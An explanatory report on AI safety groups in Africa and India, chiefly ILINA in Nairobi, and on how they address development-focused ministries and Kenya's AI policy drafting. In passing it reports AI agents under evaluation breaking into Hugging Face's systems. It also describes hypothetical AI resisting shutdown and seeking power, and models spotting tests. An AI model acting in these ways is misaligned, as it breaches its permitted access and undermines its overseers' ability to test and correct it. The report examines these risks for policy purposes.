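# AI safety groups in Africa, India and Latin America and their work with national policymakers

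## Frontier risk, development ministries and the groups between them

AI safety groups in Africa, India and Latin America are small research and training organisations that try to interest their governments in severe risks from the most capable AI systems. They work in Nairobi, Cape Town, Delhi, Chennai, Buenos Aires, Brazil and elsewhere in the Global South, now also called the Global Majority. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all the systems they worry about. The groups mostly approach officials in ministries of ICT, science or the digital economy, whose job is to bring more AI into the country for growth, jobs and public services. Seven cases show how the groups have handled the mismatch between their concerns and these ministries' goals, how much access to government they gained, and whether they changed any law, strategy or guideline.

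### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer medical questions and operate a computer, unlike a model that only reads X-rays. One example of frontier AI is GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI launched in September 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the first AI summit, uses nearly the same definition. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which largely explains why so few countries have one.

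Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such models, through misuse, loss of control or system-wide failure. GPT-6 Astra also illustrates misuse. OpenAI placed it in its own "Critical" category for cyber capability, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A criminal who got past the safeguards could use it to attack a hospital network in a country with no AI industry. The other misuse that people in the field fear most is biological. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A system-wide failure could happen if most of a country's banks ran on the same model and it made the same mistake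 in all of them on the same morning.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Until recently, every example came from a laboratory or a thought experiment. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for the severe version, in which regaining control is impossible or ruinously expensive, and that experts disagreed widely about whether it would ever happen. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the 40 experts on the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write that three conditions had occurred together in a real system, namely a goal nobody intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let it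 happen. People stopped the incident. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, that could lead to harm. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed body that runs such tests on advanced models and advises government on the results. Britain founded its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. In spring 2026, the institute ran cyber tests on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model was the second to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so such tests can miss a dangerous ability.

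### The summits and the network of institutes

Governments have discussed these risks at a series of AI summits. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, traces the series from the start. Worries about misuse and loss of control drove the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries signed a declaration and AI companies agreed to give government agencies early access to their models for testing. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary safety commitments, and the hosts widened the agenda to include innovation and inclusion, which some critics thought diluted it. France and India chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, which focused more on economic opportunity. Its closing statement gave AI safety only weak recognition, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. India then hosted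 the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. The next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and Switzerland wants the participation of developing countries to be one of its main questions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). This history is awkward for a frontier-risk group in Nairobi or Delhi, because the summits paid less attention to its subject as they moved closer to home.

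The network of AI safety institutes came out of the Seoul summit and began work in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and neither India nor any Latin American country belongs. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the title and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the network's work as a way to build public trust, adoption and jobs. Members compare testing methods, but the network makes no rules for AI companies. In July 2026 they met in Seoul as they completed their first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. The UK AI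 Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which covers topics such as how to choose a benchmark and how to draw out a model's full ability. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced that the American member would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

### What a development ministry has to deliver

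A development-focused ministry treats AI mainly as a means to growth and better public services. Ethiopia's Ministry of Innovation and Technology is fairly typical. In July 2026 its minister signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body of 29 countries headquartered in Shanghai. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), the ministry presented membership as a sign of commitment to "artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation". Safety appears as one of the organisation's several aims.

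Official plans elsewhere rank their priorities similarly. India's 2018 national strategy focused on health, farming, education, smart cities and transport, according to IDSA. The Smart Africa Alliance, a coalition of African heads of state, published a blueprint in 2021 on infrastructure, skills and bringing technology from the laboratory to the market. The South American trade bloc MERCOSUR adopted principles that give more room to workers' rights and internet access, though they also include a call for human control over AI systems. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* describes India's subsidies for computing power, its incentives for data centres, and its focus on multilingual models and on applications that compensate for limited state capacity.

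A development minister has to show results, such as more people online, new firms, and clinics that can use diagnostic tools in the local language. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so the AI problem such a minister sees every day is that too few people use it.

Frontier risk gets little of a development minister's attention, mostly for reasons that make sense given the minister's position. The ministry cannot inspect a training run in California or halt one in Hangzhou, and a developer would hardly notice a threat to keep its model out of a small market. Nor can anybody tell the ministry how likely the harm is or when it would come. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may lock in useless rules and officials who wait may be caught unprepared. A ministry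 with few specialists and one budget a year will usually wait. There is also a free-rider problem. If Kenya or Peru used scarce staff time to make frontier models safer, it would bear the full burden of work that benefited the whole world.

The groups answer that the harm can reach countries that lack the power to prevent it. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. Countries with weak cyber defences would presumably be among the worse affected. Advanced AI also affects some things development ministries already care about. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% of jobs in emerging economies are exposed to general-purpose AI, and they add that cheap automation could give rich countries less reason to send service work abroad. That would hurt any government whose growth plan relies on call centres or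 back offices.

Officials rarely reject the word "safety", but they tend to mean something wider by it. In a foreword to the same report, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and asks for fair access to computing power and data. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for an Indian safety institute partly on commercial grounds, saying that a national capacity to test AI could help fend off burdensome regulation and ease access to foreign markets. An official can agree with all of this without having thought about loss of control.

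### Three kinds of group

Groups founded to work on frontier risk, such as ILINA in Nairobi, train people, do research and talk to governments because they worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. University centres on responsible or trustworthy AI start with the systems already in use, and study whether a model is fair, reliable and explainable when, for example, a bank or a hospital relies on it. One such centre is the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai. Digital-rights organisations and technology-policy think tanks start with concerns about citizens and the state, including surveillance, data protection, competition and industrial policy. The Takshashila Institution, one of the think tanks, scores countries' AI governance on transparency, innovation, geopolitics, societal wellbeing and state capacity, but has no separate score for severe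 risks from frontier models.

A rough way to tell these organisations apart is by how much their work depends on frontier risk being real. If it turned out to be a false alarm, a frontier-risk group would have to close or find another purpose, while the university centre and the think tank would carry on much as before.

The cases focus mainly on frontier-risk groups. They also include university centres whose researchers sat on the committees that wrote national policy, or that began working on frontier risk themselves. Digital-rights groups and policy think tanks appear mainly as organisations that work alongside or compete with the frontier-risk groups, since they have often been talking to the same ministries for longer.

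In practice these categories overlap. The same person may teach at a university, advise a frontier-risk group and serve on a government committee, and it can be hard to tell in which role they attended a meeting. Methods overlap too, because a laboratory that can test a model for bias in Hindi or Swahili has some of the skills it needs to test for dangerous abilities. Groups also adapt to their audience. An organisation that cares most about loss of control may write about deepfakes because the ministry asked about them. The civil-society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report* were similarly mixed. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed that edition to frontier risks, but its reviewers still included the African Centre for Technology Studies, a policy think tank in Nairobi, and Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group on technology and society. This report classifies a group that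 fits two categories by its founding purpose and, if that does not settle it, by the argument it made to the government.

### Levels of access and the test for influence

"Working with policymakers" can mean having coffee with a junior official or helping to draft a law. A five-step scale distinguishes these levels of involvement.

1. Contact: members of the group met or wrote to officials, or officials came to one of its events.
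2. Written submission: the group sent comments to an official consultation, usually one open to anybody.
3. Invited work: a public body asked the group for a briefing, a paper, a training course or testimony.
4. Seat on a drafting body: someone from the group sat on the committee that wrote the text.
5. Identifiable change in an official text: a law, strategy or guideline contains something that traces back to the group.

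The first four steps measure access and the last measures a result, so a group need not take them in order. A group can get a clause changed through a good submission without ever meeting an official. Someone who sits on a committee for a year may have no effect on the policy.

Groups have every reason to believe that they influenced the outcome, so step five needs a test, which consists of three questions. Did the group make its request in a submission or other dated record before the text was final? Does the official text contain the point? Could the point have come from elsewhere, such as another commenter, a foreign law or the ministry's own earlier draft?

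In an invented example, the country of Marenda publishes a draft AI strategy. A four-person safety group submits six pages asking for a national register of serious AI incidents and a rule that any ministry buying a foreign model for a public service must first obtain the developer's safety evaluation results. Six months later, the final strategy contains both.

The answer to the first two questions is yes for both additions, but the answer to the third differs. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, and in Marenda a bankers' association and a university had also asked for a register, so the ministry could have taken the idea from several sources. The group therefore gets credit only for making a submission. The purchasing rule was missing from the draft, no other commenter proposed it, and none of the foreign laws that the strategy cites contains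 it. The final wording is also close to the group's own, so the rule counts as step five.

Even then, the group's influence is only probable. A consultant may have suggested the same rule in an unpublished memo, and many governments do not release the comments they receive. The test can also miss real influence. If the group had talked an official out of a bad clause by telephone, the final text would not show it. On balance, the test probably gives the groups too little credit, but that seems better than giving them too much, since most accounts of their influence come from the groups themselves.

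## ILINA in Nairobi: its training, research and case to African governments

The ILINA Program, based in Nairobi, trains young Africans for careers in AI safety and publishes research on the harm frontier AI could do in African countries. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a legal scholar who studied at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and at Harvard and is working on a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. Two papers, from December 2024 and February 2026, contain most of ILINA's case to African governments. The 2026 paper is narrower and gives a ministry more to act on, but it weakens part of the 2024 argument.

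### From longtermism to AI safety

ILINA started with wider aims. Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant for Abungu to organise a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates in English-speaking Africa. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. Longtermism, a view common in the movement, is that protecting people who will live far in the future is a moral priority. CSER's *Existential Risk Dialogues* (2024), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, still described ILINA early that year as a fellowship on wellbeing today, global catastrophic risks and the long-term future.

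By then ILINA had run a seminar and a fellowship for two years. In a call posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, ILINA Program (2024) offered a 12-week seminar from June, in person in Nairobi or online from anywhere in Africa. Fellows then worked on a project for at least 20 hours a week from September to November, with a mentor and a $3,500 stipend. They could choose AI governance, technical AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), pandemics or animal welfare. Earlier participants had gone on to a research fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy institute in Oxford, to the AI Futures Fellowship, and to a training programme at Animal Advocacy Africa. The call does not include the number of people ILINA admitted, so it is unclear whether these destinations were typical of its alumni.

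The 2025 seminar was entirely about AI. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* lists nine weekly classes on AI and its governance, from how a computer works to who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and three on research skills. One class covered how much evidence a government needs before it imposes stricter rules, and another covered whether people overstate the risks. Abungu told participants that most of the examples would come from the United States and the European Union. Most of the relevant law is there, but graduates would probably know the EU's AI Act better than they know how an African ICT ministry works.

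The fellowship narrowed in the same way. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists six kinds of project, and biology appears only in a question about AI-assisted attacks. One item is research on how to make Global South governments more concerned about the existential risks of highly capable AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or its whole future. Another is about how those governments can influence AI's development. The first item is worded as if governments ought to be more concerned, and the only open question is how to persuade them.

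ILINA has since tried to pay its fellows more. In a request on Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable funding, it planned a $12,000 stipend for each junior research fellow. This was more than three times the 2024 figure and was meant to match similar fellowships elsewhere. Some of ILINA's work is now technical. On the personal page *Now* (2026), the fellow ashioyajotham describes a project to detect and correct deceptive behaviour inside a model while it runs, and to check whether the correction still works in Swahili.

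### Why poorer countries should care: the 2024 argument

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) discussed the role of Global South countries in governing catastrophic AI risk. A year later, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) made a fuller case. It was ILINA's main statement to governments, and the Canadian think tank CIGI published it. Marie Victoire Iradukunda, who led the work with Abungu, was a former ILINA fellow who was by then studying law at Harvard.

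They begin by saying that they expected the leading models to become "highly capable AI", meaning systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, in five to ten years. That forecast looks less bold now. Their example of an AI agent acting in the outside world was one that ordered a pizza by telephone. Within two years, agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face.

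They then argue that such AI will spread everywhere, as earlier technology did. In Myanmar, the share of people with internet access rose from under 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and the platforms that brought news and jobs also carried hate speech. AI use is still low across much of Africa, but several of the harms they describe don't depend on local use. For example, a firm in Ohio can replace a call centre in Nairobi with software.

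Most of the paper describes six harms, which Abungu and colleagues tie to weaknesses that many Global South countries share. The first is economic. These countries compete on cheap labour, so if machines become cheaper, companies will move the work back to their own countries, and the gains will go to the countries that own the technology. This is plausible, but it leaves out what the same AI might do for a country short of doctors or teachers. *AI and the Global South* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, expects large benefits as well as risks. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), the answer depends on which constraints hold a country back and whether AI eases them. The economic argument also has a political problem, because a minister who accepts it could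 reasonably conclude that the country needs more AI, sooner.

The case on armed conflict is stronger. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Abungu and colleagues expect highly capable AI to let small groups carry out larger attacks, including cyberattacks on infrastructure and perhaps biological attacks. They answer the objection that such groups could not afford the technology by pointing to foreign suppliers. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates already face accusations of arming the sides in Sudan's war. Local weakness does change the size of this risk, and a defence ministry would recognise the problem.

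On authoritarianism, they argue that AI would make surveillance and censorship cheap and would give rulers enforcers that never refuse an order. Courts and civil society in many of these countries are too weak to stop this. History supports them, since about 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military rule by the early 1980s. But they are asking governments to guard against something governments themselves would do, so an official might agree in private and still not want to raise it at work.

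The sections on manipulation and culture have weaker evidence. Abungu and colleagues argue that people in the Global South trust technology more and have less schooling, so AI systems could manipulate them more easily. They cite a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did, although they exclude China from their definition of the Global South. They cite a safari company's website for literacy rates. On culture, they argue that models trained mostly on Western data will spread Western norms. Researchers have documented this bias in existing models, but it differs greatly from the sudden, large-scale harm that usually counts as frontier risk.

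The last risk is mass death. An AI system with goals that differ from what people want might resist shutdown, gather resources and seek power, and in the worst case everyone could die. This worry is the closest to ILINA's origins, and the only one with no mechanism specific to the Global South. Abungu and colleagues instead argue that such deaths would be especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it.

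The paper concludes that domestic rules will not do enough, so governments should try to influence highly capable AI while companies are still developing it. People can get around a national block with a virtual private network, and most of the data centres are abroad. These limits apply to a ban on a chatbot, but the paper overlooks a government's power to decide what its own hospitals, schools and tax office buy. It recommends that governments appoint expert study groups specifically on highly capable AI, address the risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press companies and Western states.

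The argument is weakest where it moves from "we should influence them" to "we can." Abungu and colleagues do not explain why a company in San Francisco would listen to a coalition of small markets. ILINA's fellowship call for the following year still listed the available means of influence as a research topic.

Critics from the Global South have also attacked the emphasis on future systems. At a February 2025 panel, recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Ben Kereopa-Yorke of the University of New South Wales argued that the AI safety movement had failed because it focused on undefined futures and ignored present damage, such as the water and power that data centres use in the Pacific. Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, partly addressed this criticism by defining AI safety as preventing societal harm from frontier systems, including current risks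 that could grow as the systems do.

Ministries tend to raise a simpler objection, that AI safety is a luxury for countries that have already dealt with electricity and clinics. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already reached Africa, and that technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. This reply works for those harms but much less well for loss of control, which a minister can still call distant. Iluobe and Selvan also read 35 speeches and public statements from 2023 to 2026 and the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union. Every strategy strongly emphasised development, and risks from increasingly capable frontier systems got little attention in any of these documents. Two co-authors of ILINA's February 2026 paper commented on the essay, so it is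 not entirely independent of ILINA. Still, if ILINA's 2024 argument had persuaded many governments, the documents should have shown some sign of it.

### The portability gap

In the second paper, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers test frontier models under Western conditions and assume the results hold elsewhere. They call this mismatch the portability gap. Five of the nine authors work at ILINA. One of them is Gathoni Ireri, who studied psychology and is also a research assistant at the University of Cape Town, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*.

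The gap has two sources. An evaluator may test only the model's outputs and ignore the people, equipment and institutions around it. Or the evaluator may test the model with all of these in a London hospital, and the results may mislead a clinic in rural Rwanda. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal coverage. Frontier AI is arriving in these places. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

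Imagine that an AI assistant gives the same wrong advice about a new infection in all 1,000 clinics. A doctor in a well-staffed hospital would probably notice, but perhaps nobody would in a clinic with one exhausted nurse and a failing connection. If the mistake kills two people at each clinic, 2,000 people die, even though the model passed its tests and no component broke.

Ireri and colleagues analyse such a case with three terms from disaster research. The hazard is the source of danger, here the wrong advice. The vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do harm, such as the lack of anyone to check the advice. The exposure is where the two meet, here the patients who depend on those clinics. Their historical example is the World Health Organization's campaign against malaria in the 1950s and 1960s, which applied much the same plan everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed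 in Africa, where health systems were weaker and far more people were at risk of malaria.

A severe AI risk must also meet two further conditions, amplification and suddenness. Amplification means that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. Suddenness means that the harm comes fast enough to overwhelm the people and institutions that would normally cope with it, so 1,000 deaths spread over a decade would not qualify.

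Amplification is a hard condition to apply. Ireri and colleagues use past atrocities to calibrate their scale, including Côte d'Ivoire's crisis after the 2010 election, when at least 3,000 people died in five months without any involvement of frontier AI. If one side in a similar crisis today used a chatbot to write its propaganda, an investigator would struggle to show that the killing depended on the chatbot. The clinics example is difficult for the same reason, because some of the 2,000 patients might have died even if no AI had been used.

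Ireri and colleagues expect the gap to exist in other regions too, and their case for local testing does not depend on Africa being unique. At the Brookings panel, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made a similar proposal for Southeast Asia, where evaluators would need to know how scam centres operate before they could judge how much AI would help those centres. Both proposals still lack a demonstration. Ireri and colleagues ran no evaluation for the paper, and they describe no frontier model that passed its tests elsewhere and then caused severe harm in Africa.

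### Five per cent of GDP

The threshold for severe damage varies. Ireri and colleagues cite the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025, both of which set it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. ILINA keeps the thousands of deaths but replaces the dollar figure with 5% of a country's annual GDP.

The table applies both measures, using the World Bank figures in the paper and $200 billion as an example of the companies' level.

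| Economy | GDP | 5% of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | about 154% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | about 24,300% |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | about 5.6% |

A loss of $200 billion, the figure the companies use, would equal more than 18 months of Kenya's economic output and 20 times its foreign reserves of about $10 billion. It would be more than 200 times the GDP of São Tomé and Príncipe. Britain's row is the most persuasive, because 5% of its GDP is nearly the amount the companies already use. ILINA is in effect asking the companies to treat a disaster in Kenya as they would one in Britain that cost the same share of GDP.

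The proposal has some odd results, though. California and New York both set their legal thresholds at about $1 billion. ILINA's threshold of 5 per cent of GDP is lower than that only in economies smaller than $20 billion. For Kenya it is 6.5 times as high, and so more permissive than the American state laws. ILINA also adjusts the financial threshold to the size of the country, but keeps the threshold of 2,500 deaths the same everywhere. That many deaths would be about 1 per cent of the population of São Tomé and Príncipe, which has roughly a quarter of a million people, but a tiny fraction of Nigeria's. Ireri and colleagues discuss a second tier, of hundreds of deaths within weeks, that would help small countries, but they leave it out of the definition they recommend.

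The change would also matter less for risks such as a biological attack that killed thousands of Kenyans, which would already meet the companies' definition. The new threshold mainly adds local economic damage, such as a cyberattack that stopped a country's payments for weeks. Ireri and colleagues are right that a uniform figure in the hundreds of billions makes such a loss easy to miss.

### Finding the threats in advance

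Evaluators need a threat model, a structured account of how harm could occur, before they can decide what to test. Ireri and colleagues match the available methods to conditions common in African countries.

A group with little money can start with reference class forecasting. It looks for similar past events, such as epidemics or power failures, checks how they usually went, and adjusts for what is new about AI. This takes little more than desk research with public data, but it works badly when the technology does something without precedent. Scenario planning, in which researchers imagine several futures and check whether a policy would hold up in each, is also cheap. Ireri and colleagues recommend it for places with poor internet access, where AI could still do harm through people who use it elsewhere. For example, someone in the capital might use a model to write incitement and spread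 it by radio or text message to villages where no one has ever seen a chatbot.

Where technical experts are scarce, the paper recommends structured expert elicitation, in which organisers ask specialists for probabilities and give more weight to specialists who did well on questions with known answers. AI researchers, often abroad, would estimate what a model can do, and local health officials or conflict analysts would estimate what would happen if somebody used it in their country. This division seems sensible because few people know both subjects well.

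For weak states, Ireri and colleagues favour system-theoretic process analysis, which treats an accident as a failure of control. An analyst maps how the AI system, its operators, its sensors and the regulator affect one another, then looks for points where a command could be wrong, late or missing. If safety depends on an operator who can stop the AI over the internet, and the internet often fails, the AI must be able to stop safely by itself. This method takes considerable resources, as the paper acknowledges, and weak states have few. In countries at war, the paper recommends hybrid threat modelling, which combines several techniques and takes account of local grievances, armed groups and their foreign backers.

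### What the paper concedes about misalignment

All of this concerns AI making existing dangers worse. Ireri and colleagues also ask whether misalignment, in which an AI pursues something its developers and users did not intend, could arise in a way specific to Africa. They conclude that it probably could not.

They reach this conclusion by looking at how developers build a model. The mathematics of training is the same everywhere, so a model that learns to exploit a loophole in its reward will do so "in Lagos or London". African developers also use the same model designs as everyone else. Data varies between places, but Ireri and colleagues argue that African data is part of a common human range. An unfamiliar setting can therefore expose an existing flaw in a model, but it does not create a new kind of flaw. For instance, safety training might work in English but fail in a language that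 was rare in the model's training data.

This is a large concession for a group that grew out of concern about existential risk. If misalignment works the same way everywhere, a Kenyan ministry has no special national reason to study it, and the free-rider problem returns. The argument is now stronger for AI companies than for ministries, because anyone in the world who can type a Swahili sentence can get past a safeguard that fails in Swahili.

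But the concession may go further than it needs to. Ireri and colleagues show that the causes of misalignment are universal, but not that its consequences are. In their own account, malaria did far more damage where health systems were weak. Similarly, a misaligned agent running part of a power grid would be more dangerous in a country with few engineers able to take over by hand. So there is still a local reason to prepare for misalignment, even if there is none to research its causes.

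### What testing would cost, and what governments should do

Ireri and colleagues present cost as a serious barrier, but one of their figures appears to be wrong. They estimate that a project using 50 million output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), at $10 per million, could cost $6,000 a month. At that price, the tokens would cost $500, and $6,000 would cover a year of such use. Their footnote cites only a price-comparison website. A team would pay more than $500 if it tested several models and included the cost of inputs, but this kind of testing looks affordable for a small group. Running the largest open models on one's own machines is much more expensive, with hardware costing $40,000 to $300,000.

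Free tools such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, lower the cost further. Good local data and access to models may be harder to get than money. Chege pointed out at the Brookings panel that AI companies alone decide which parts of a model to release and to whom, and that African researchers could lose out as governments treat advanced AI as a matter of national security.

The paper recommends that African policymakers write detailed safety evaluation requirements, in proportion to the risk, into the AI strategies and laws they are already drafting. It also recommends building the capacity to carry out those requirements through laws that support local datasets, funding for African AI safety research, and exchanges between national safety bodies and their counterparts in the countries where developers are based. ILINA would stand to gain from the research funding.

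An evaluation requirement suits a development-focused ministry better than anything in the 2024 paper. It applies to products the ministry is about to buy, and an official can defend it as a way to ensure a clinic's new software works. Finding the capacity to carry out evaluations is harder. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, report that an international index found no evidence of local activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in 30 of the 41 African countries it covered. Such a country could not check a developer's test results, let alone produce its own, and would have to borrow expertise from a neighbour or a shared institution such as the proposed Africa AI Council. Kenya was the only African country where the index found evidence in all three of its categories (government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups),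 so ILINA is at least making its request in the country best prepared to consider it.

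## Kenya: who helps write national AI policy

Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, four months before it launched a national AI strategy. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the network's first meeting in San Francisco. According to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, the members planned to work on AI-generated content, tests of foundation models (large models that many other products run on) and risk assessments for advanced AI. Kenya had no institute of its own, and a draft policy from July 2026 still lists one among the bodies to create.

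Membership gave the frontier-risk groups in Nairobi an official with a stated interest in their subject. But the ICT ministry is responsible for both the AI strategy and the AI policy, and Thigo answers to the president instead. He also does development work. JKUAT, a public university near Nairobi, credits him with establishing its AI training centre in December 2025.

### The AI strategy

The ministry launched the AI Strategy 2025–2030 in March 2025. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance is one of four "enablers" that support them. Kenya's entry in an OECD database, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), describes the uses the government wants first, such as multilingual chatbots for public services and clinics, advice for farmers, and tutoring systems. The entry refers to "AI risk and safety mechanisms" once, without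 saying which risks. It does not mention frontier AI, loss of control, model evaluation or a safety institute.

Under the strategy, the government would write a national AI policy and start with soft rules, then pass an AI act as the technology matured in Kenya. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, lists these plans. The policy was therefore the next document to work on for anyone who wanted to influence Kenyan law.

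The strategy's drafters consulted widely, through interviews, focus groups, town-hall meetings in county innovation hubs and an online survey. Foreign governments paid for much of the work. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data credits the European Union and Germany's development ministry, whose agency GIZ carried out the project. At the launch, Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy also thanked Canadian and British public funders. Gichana (2026) recalls in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* that some Kenyan technology-policy specialists thought the strategy premature and too close to the EU's model.

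The strategy is in its second year and short of money. It is expected to cost about 152 billion shillings (more than US$1 billion) over five years. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026) found no line for it in the 2026/27 national budget.

### The committee that drafted the policy

Work on the policy began in November 2025 with a workshop in Nairobi. The ministry held it with KICTANet and UK International Development, according to TechAfrica News' *Kenya Launches Inception Workshop to Develop National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2025). KICTANet, the Kenya ICT Action Network, brings together people and organisations interested in technology policy.

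A technical committee then took over the drafting. According to iAfrica, the ministry leads the process, KICTANet is the lead implementing partner, and the British High Commission provides funding and, where the committee wants it, expertise. The plan was to meet with each sector in February 2026, have substantial drafts by March and finish by June.

Chepkorir (2026), in *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*, writes that the committee's members came from universities, civil society, government and start-ups. iAfrica adds that their fields included ethics, data governance, infrastructure and AI safety. Neither names the members, and no list appears to be public. KICTANet, which works on technology policy rather than frontier risk, is therefore the only Kenyan organisation outside government with a known place in the drafting. That role is step four on the scale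 of access.

The missing names matter because the member responsible for "AI safety" could be a researcher who studies dangerous capabilities in frontier models or a lawyer who works on data leaks. If someone from ILINA held that seat, ILINA would have had more access than any public evidence shows.

### Thigo and the safety groups in New Delhi

ILINA's clearest public contact with the Kenyan government was an hour-long roundtable at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, shortly before the committee's first full drafts were due. ILINA held it with AI Safety South Africa, a nonprofit in Cape Town. Thigo sat on the panel with three researchers. Michelle Malonza, a co-author of ILINA's 2023 paper on Global South countries, moderated with a colleague called Zach. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) contains a machine transcript that spells Thigo's name "Tigo" and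 apparently turns ILINA into "ELENA".

The groups used the hour to ask questions, not to present their own case. Zach began by asking Thigo which outcomes from AI would be undesirable for Africa. Thigo named systems that make people dependent instead of building their abilities. He also named systems that extract African data while the value goes elsewhere, which he called "digital neocolonialism". He thought systems built without African knowledge and culture were the worst, and described them as an existential threat, almost the extinction of a civilisation.

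Jonathan Shock, a mathematician who directs the University of Cape Town's AI initiative, thought it was extremely important to study the possibility of AI getting out of control. But he was more worried about disinformation, which had already appeared around elections in Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, often in campaigns against women politicians. He added that one person could now build an AI agent to run such a campaign.

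Thigo also said that African countries had some AI strategies but no real AI policies, and that his colleagues in the public sector thought AI meant ChatGPT. Safety was such a low priority for them, he said, that they were not thinking about it. He wanted Africans to redefine existential risk as harm to society, above all threats to democracy and social harmony. He put the chance of models going rogue at nil ("The chances of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa, come on"). He called the subject science fiction, but also important work that a few scientists could do.

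His priorities are easy to defend, because Kenya holds a general election in 2027 and an official who ignored disinformation to worry about rogue AI would be neglecting the nearer problem. His reason for dismissing loss of control is much weaker. A nuclear button in Africa is about the easiest version of the risk to ridicule, and the groups' argument doesn't depend on it. An AI agent that escaped control in California could damage a Kenyan bank or phone network without anyone in Africa doing anything. Within months of the roundtable, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which was far from a catastrophe but suggests that the probability is not nil.

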